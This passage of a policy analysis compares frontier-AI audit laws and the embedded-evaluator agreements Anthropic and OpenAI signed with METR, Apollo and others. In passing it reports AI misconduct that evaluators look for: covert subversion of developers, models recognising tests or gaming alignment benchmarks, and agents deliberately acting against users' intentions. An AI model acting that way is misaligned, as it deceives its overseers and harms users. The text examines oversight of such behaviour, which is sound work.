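LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the law as setting "access, reporting, retention, and publication requirements for audit results", but does not cover how much a developer may redact. Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Because the developer makes this report, an evaluator that disagrees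 about whether an event qualifies needs its own way to report to the authorities. California's SB 53 provides one by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

California enacted two further laws in September 2026. SB 813 lets evaluation organisations seek an official designation by showing their expertise, independence and methods, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Kalkar and colleagues point out that SB 813 doesn't require any developer to be evaluated. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce.

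| Measure and status | Is outside evaluation mandatory? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who sees the full report? | May the developer edit it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Code**, published July 2025; AI Act duties apply from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | For signatories, with two exceptions | Developer | AI Office, subject to confidentiality | No; the evaluator controls publication | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
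| **Illinois SB 315**, in force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes, every year | Developer | Depends on the law's access rules | Depends on its publication rules | $3 million per violation |
| **California SB 53**, in force since 1 January 2026 | No; developers disclose their use of evaluators | Developer | No rule | No rule | $1 million per violation |
| **California SB 813**, enacted September 2026; designations by 2028 | No | Developer, if it wants an evaluation | – | – | None for going without an evaluation |
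| **California AB 1405**, enacted September 2026; registration by 2029 | No | Developer, if it wants an audit | – | – | – |
| **New York RAISE Act**, in force 1 January 2027 | No | Developer | No rule | No rule | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **FRONTIER AI Act**, introduced July 2026; still a bill in October | Would be, every six months | Commerce would license evaluators | – | – | – |

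A dash marks a point that Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American legislation leaves open. The source for the Illinois penalty is Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*, which also reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law. An auditor or a member of the public therefore can't sue under it.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as variations on one template, so other states may copy the audit requirement. But Congress could override some of these laws, as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would.

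### Mandates now or later

The main argument for a mandate is that the developers with the most to hide can decline voluntary assessment, and even the White House Accord is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues add that publishing more information can't replace outside scrutiny, because many relevant details are legitimately secret and need expert interpretation. A legal duty would also let an evaluator complain to a regulator instead of bringing a lawsuit it can't afford.

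A mandate also seems to have public support. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed. The poll can't establish which law would work.

Those who want voluntary practice to develop before audits are mandated can argue that evaluators have done too few on-site assessments for anyone to know what a good one looks like. Kalkar and colleagues, who support independent verification, warn that "momentum is outpacing design" and that mandates without sound institutions could let industry capture oversight. A law that specified today's methods might require tests that models had learned to recognise. If every developer suddenly needed an audit, the shortage of qualified evaluators would also favour evaluation firms that could hire quickly over those that could find faults. Brundage and colleagues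 are also concerned that audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors, while California is setting standards for evaluators without requiring anyone to use them. If California designates evaluators by 2028 as planned, Illinois developers could choose auditors from that list, though SB 315's description does not suggest that they must.

While testing methods remain uncertain, legislatures have good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but that uncertainty is a weak reason to let developers suppress results. A legislature can ban retaliation against evaluators, limit delays to 30 business days or require companies to disclose each assessment when it begins without knowing the best way to test for deception. These rules would also protect evaluators working under voluntary agreements, and the legislature could add requirements for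 particular kinds of assessment later.

Any mandate also needs a penalty large enough to deter violations. Illinois's maximum fine of $3 million is five to ten times Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the most basic audit, so that audit is cheaper than the maximum fine. But the fine could be less than the annual cost of a high-assurance audit, and far less than a delayed release might cost a developer. Even a large fine achieves little if the regulator doesn't impose it, as the reporting of drug trials shows. The Illinois attorney general will need the staff to read the audits and the willingness to act on them.

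## The agreements signed since September 2026 compared with the promises

Illinois will not require audits until 2028, so for now evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI rely mainly on the rights they can negotiate. Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator six days after Amodei's essay and began giving METR employee-like access in October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to what Amodei promised, but METR is the only evaluator that has them. OpenAI's agreements give evaluators much less than the employee-level access Altman promised, but more than the company allowed in June.

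### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators will see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. It also describes three levels of access.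 Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is at the highest level.

Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports on its risks, incidents and practices. It can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may describe the kind of information Anthropic removed and say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. With only a materiality statement, an evaluator could tell readers that evidence was missing, but not whether it thought the removal was justified.

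These categories look narrower than the ones in Amodei's essay, which included anything commercially sensitive. But in its update, Anthropic cites information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material it can't make public, and neither clearly counts as "architecture". METR would probably need both to explain how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under older, broader terms, so the embedded team's reports will be the first test of the new ones.

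Anthropic compares the arrangement to the supervision of large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison is unfavourable to Anthropic because large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of earlier examinations. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. They will certainly have to leave a lot unexamined. Still, if all six work full time, they will put in as much working time every two and a half days as David Rein did in his three weeks at Anthropic.

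Much less is settled for Faculty, Accenture's AI business. In October, Anthropic and Faculty were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Faculty will need permission to publish if Anthropic places it at the lowest level, but won't need it if Anthropic chooses the middle level.

Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay for their own work, a description that fits METR. Anthropic is also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, according to the October update.

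### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI offers its evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers and engineers.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developer's intentions. thezvi quotes the claims from OpenAI's announcement, and in plain words they are:

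- training did not give models an incentive to subvert;
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will find it easier to refute these claims than to confirm them, especially the third. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricts Apollo's access to agreed models, periods and questions. If a model attempted subversion four times in a year, at random, and Apollo could read three months of that year's logs, those logs would have a 32% chance of containing none of the attempts. One attempt in the logs would disprove the claim.

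OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold data simply because they are unfavourable. Even after speaking to an approved employee, Apollo has to send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI.

METR's agreement covers OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by reward). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in that run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two sides agree on the scope of that assessment.

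Transluce has about six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after training. So far the two organisations only intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, covering more models and how OpenAI uses test results when it decides on a release. The later work could be more valuable, because good tests do little for safety if executives can ignore the results.

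Goodfire will embed researchers who use its software to study what happens inside models during training and to help correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some findings, but the agreement seems more like technical help for OpenAI's researchers than outside scrutiny.

| Agreement | Duration and team | Systems and data | Contact with staff | Who sets the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–METR | Began in October; six people | Broadly what Anthropic's risk teams can use | Staff encouraged to share information | METR |
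| Anthropic–Faculty | – | Unsettled in October | – | – |
| OpenAI–Apollo | Four months; six people | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Only staff OpenAI selects | Agreed with OpenAI |
| OpenAI–METR | – | Checkpoints, task records and monitoring records from one training run | – | METR, within that run |
| OpenAI–Transluce | About six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety-case documents | Researchers OpenAI approves | Agreed with OpenAI |
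| OpenAI–Goodfire | – | Training runs and model internals | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Mainly OpenAI's research needs |

A dash marks a point that the accounts by Reuters, Infobae and thezvi leave open.

### How far the access falls short

Anthropic's agreement with METR names a group of employees for comparison, as a promise of parity should. OpenAI's phrase "some of the same internal resources" names no such group and could describe almost any contractor's access.

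Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the pilots are short, that evaluators lack access to Slack, and that there are limits on whom they may talk to. He also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei made that check the first task of embedded evaluators in the essay Altman said he agreed with. Without it, an evaluator at OpenAI could assess a training run well and never learn that staff had skipped a safety review before a launch.

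Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the evaluation team. People who will see unreleased models need some vetting, and Anthropic presumably does it too. But OpenAI should have to give a security reason for rejecting someone, because otherwise it could turn away a researcher who had criticised it.

The pilots are still much larger than anything OpenAI allowed before. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will put in 24 months of work in total, compared with 18 days for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The terms on publication have also improved. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked through an API under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

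### One training run instead of a broad survey

METR had asked for more than it got. The alignment part of its October proposal on loss-of-control risks also covers a developer's internal incidents. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

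OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". The proposal is for "a broad survey of misalignment". Under the agreement, METR can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, all from a single run.

Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. Checkpoints from different stages of the run could reveal misbehaviour that the finished model no longer shows. OpenAI can't easily substitute a better-behaved run, because "largest" is an objective criterion. However, a smaller run could still be more dangerous, for instance if it trained a model mostly on hacking tasks.

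The absence of internal incidents from the scope is harder to defend. METR had wanted to analyse them and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. Its spring report on four companies documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. OpenAI's lawyers would now have an obvious reason to keep incident files away from outsiders, but the lawsuit can't fully explain the omission because OpenAI and the evaluators were already negotiating over scope in early October.

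An assessment of one run can't establish whether the misbehaviour METR finds there is typical of OpenAI's training. If METR finds little misbehaviour, readers will learn even less about OpenAI's other runs.

### What the evaluators may publish

| Agreement | What the evaluator may publish | Redaction | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–METR | Assessments of risks, incidents and practices, without prior approval | Narrow categories; METR may publicly dispute a removal | METR takes no payment |
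| Anthropic–Faculty | Unsettled in October | – | Anthropic |
| OpenAI–Apollo | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, including evidence; not merely because a finding is unfavourable | – |
| OpenAI–METR | – | – | METR takes no payment |
| OpenAI–Transluce | Its conclusions, but no results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
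| OpenAI–Goodfire | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds | – | – |

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess, so readers can see where OpenAI's limits on access affected the work. Apollo says OpenAI may "request" redactions. Infobae reports that OpenAI can limit what supporting evidence becomes public, which sounds more like a power to require redactions even if Apollo objects.

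The separate rule on attestation affects Apollo more than it would affect a team with free access to staff, because Apollo has fewer people and files to check an employee's statements against.

### Measured against the Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer. METR's agreement with Anthropic appears to meet both conditions, apart from the permitted redactions. SecureBio needs permission to publish, and OpenAI bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, so neither evaluator has full editorial control. Accenture doesn't meet the condition on other business because it has commercial ties to Anthropic.

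OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the condition that a company embed several expert organisations. It has four with different specialities, although only Apollo and METR will directly examine whether its models misbehave. Anthropic works with three and has given only METR the highest level of access, so no other outside team there has the access to correct METR if it misreads something. METR is also the only evaluator with agreements at both companies, which lets it compare them but makes a great deal depend on its judgement. The ban on simultaneous work under discussion in October might have prevented it from signing both.

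METR's remit at Anthropic includes incidents and safety practices as well as models, as the Forum asks in its letter. OpenAI's agreements cover parts of training, testing and monitoring, but not how the company is run.

Both companies have been fairly open about their terms. OpenAI published enough, including the unflattering footnote about METR, for its critics to identify the gaps. The evaluators also announced their own limits. Readers know less about Faculty than about any of OpenAI's four evaluators.

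The letter also calls for protection from retaliation, according to Reuters, which is hard to guarantee when agreements are as short as OpenAI's.

### The dispute over Altman's promise

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October argue that the structure of the November agreements makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants to. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Mikita Balesni writes that in his last week at the company he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. Altman had already committed to "continued, employee-like access", so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He writes that nobody had a good answer.

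Some negotiation was inevitable, because a short post on X can't specify which files an evaluator may open. Anthropic needed a month to reach terms with an evaluator it already knew well. But Balesni's account suggests that OpenAI did the opposite of offering parity, by starting from restricted access and making evaluators argue for each addition.

OpenAI could dispute Balesni's word "continued" by arguing that it never committed to a permanent arrangement. Altman agreed with an essay that called for ongoing access, but in the part of his reply about OpenAI's own evaluators, he promised only employee-level access. OpenAI can't make the same argument about the level of access, because that promise was plain and the agreements don't meet it.

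Nathan Calvin, who follows AI policy, calls METR's part "extremely narrow", but he considers the four collaborations reasonable and would welcome them as a first step towards evaluations with better scope and permissions. Mowshowitz is also glad that OpenAI is doing this with credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, and he hopes the pilots will lead to what Altman promised. His main worry is that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge. The Accord is much easier to satisfy, so a company that wanted to lower expectations would cite it, but a company might also cite it just because it was newer and more official.

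OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says more embedded work will follow. It says that norms for embedded assessments "have yet to be standardized", and that it developed its procedures with input from the evaluators. The procedures are meant to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments.

There is also a scientific case for starting with pilots. In September, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies rarely make structured safety claims that an outsider could prove false, and a model that scores well on an alignment benchmark may have learned to game it. The four claims in Apollo's agreement partly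 answer this complaint, because each could turn out to be wrong.

Uncertainty about methods is a good reason to try several kinds of assessment and to keep the early ones small, but it doesn't explain why Apollo can't choose whom to interview or why Transluce can't publish results on internal models. If anything, it is a reason for fewer restrictions. Cotra thinks the field can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgement, and other researchers can improve a new method only if they can see the evidence it produced.

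OpenAI could answer its critics by setting an end date for the pilot phase and specifying which employees' level of access it will give evaluators after that. The Transluce follow-on is an early opportunity to do both.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google and Meta took part in METR's spring report before Amodei wrote his essay. METR designed that exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company has a new product to release. Google or Meta could therefore add an on-site test like the one Anthropic accepted in March to a later round, without devising a new scheme.

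xAI has given METR access to models and free use of them, according to METR. Neither Musk's endorsement of Amodei's essay nor Satya Nadella's general support added a commitment, and Microsoft did not sign the White House Accord either.

The Accord is the firmer commitment for Google, Meta and xAI, but it contains little that evaluators can hold the companies to. The one-page document lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures and leaves open how the reviews should work, as Reuters points out.
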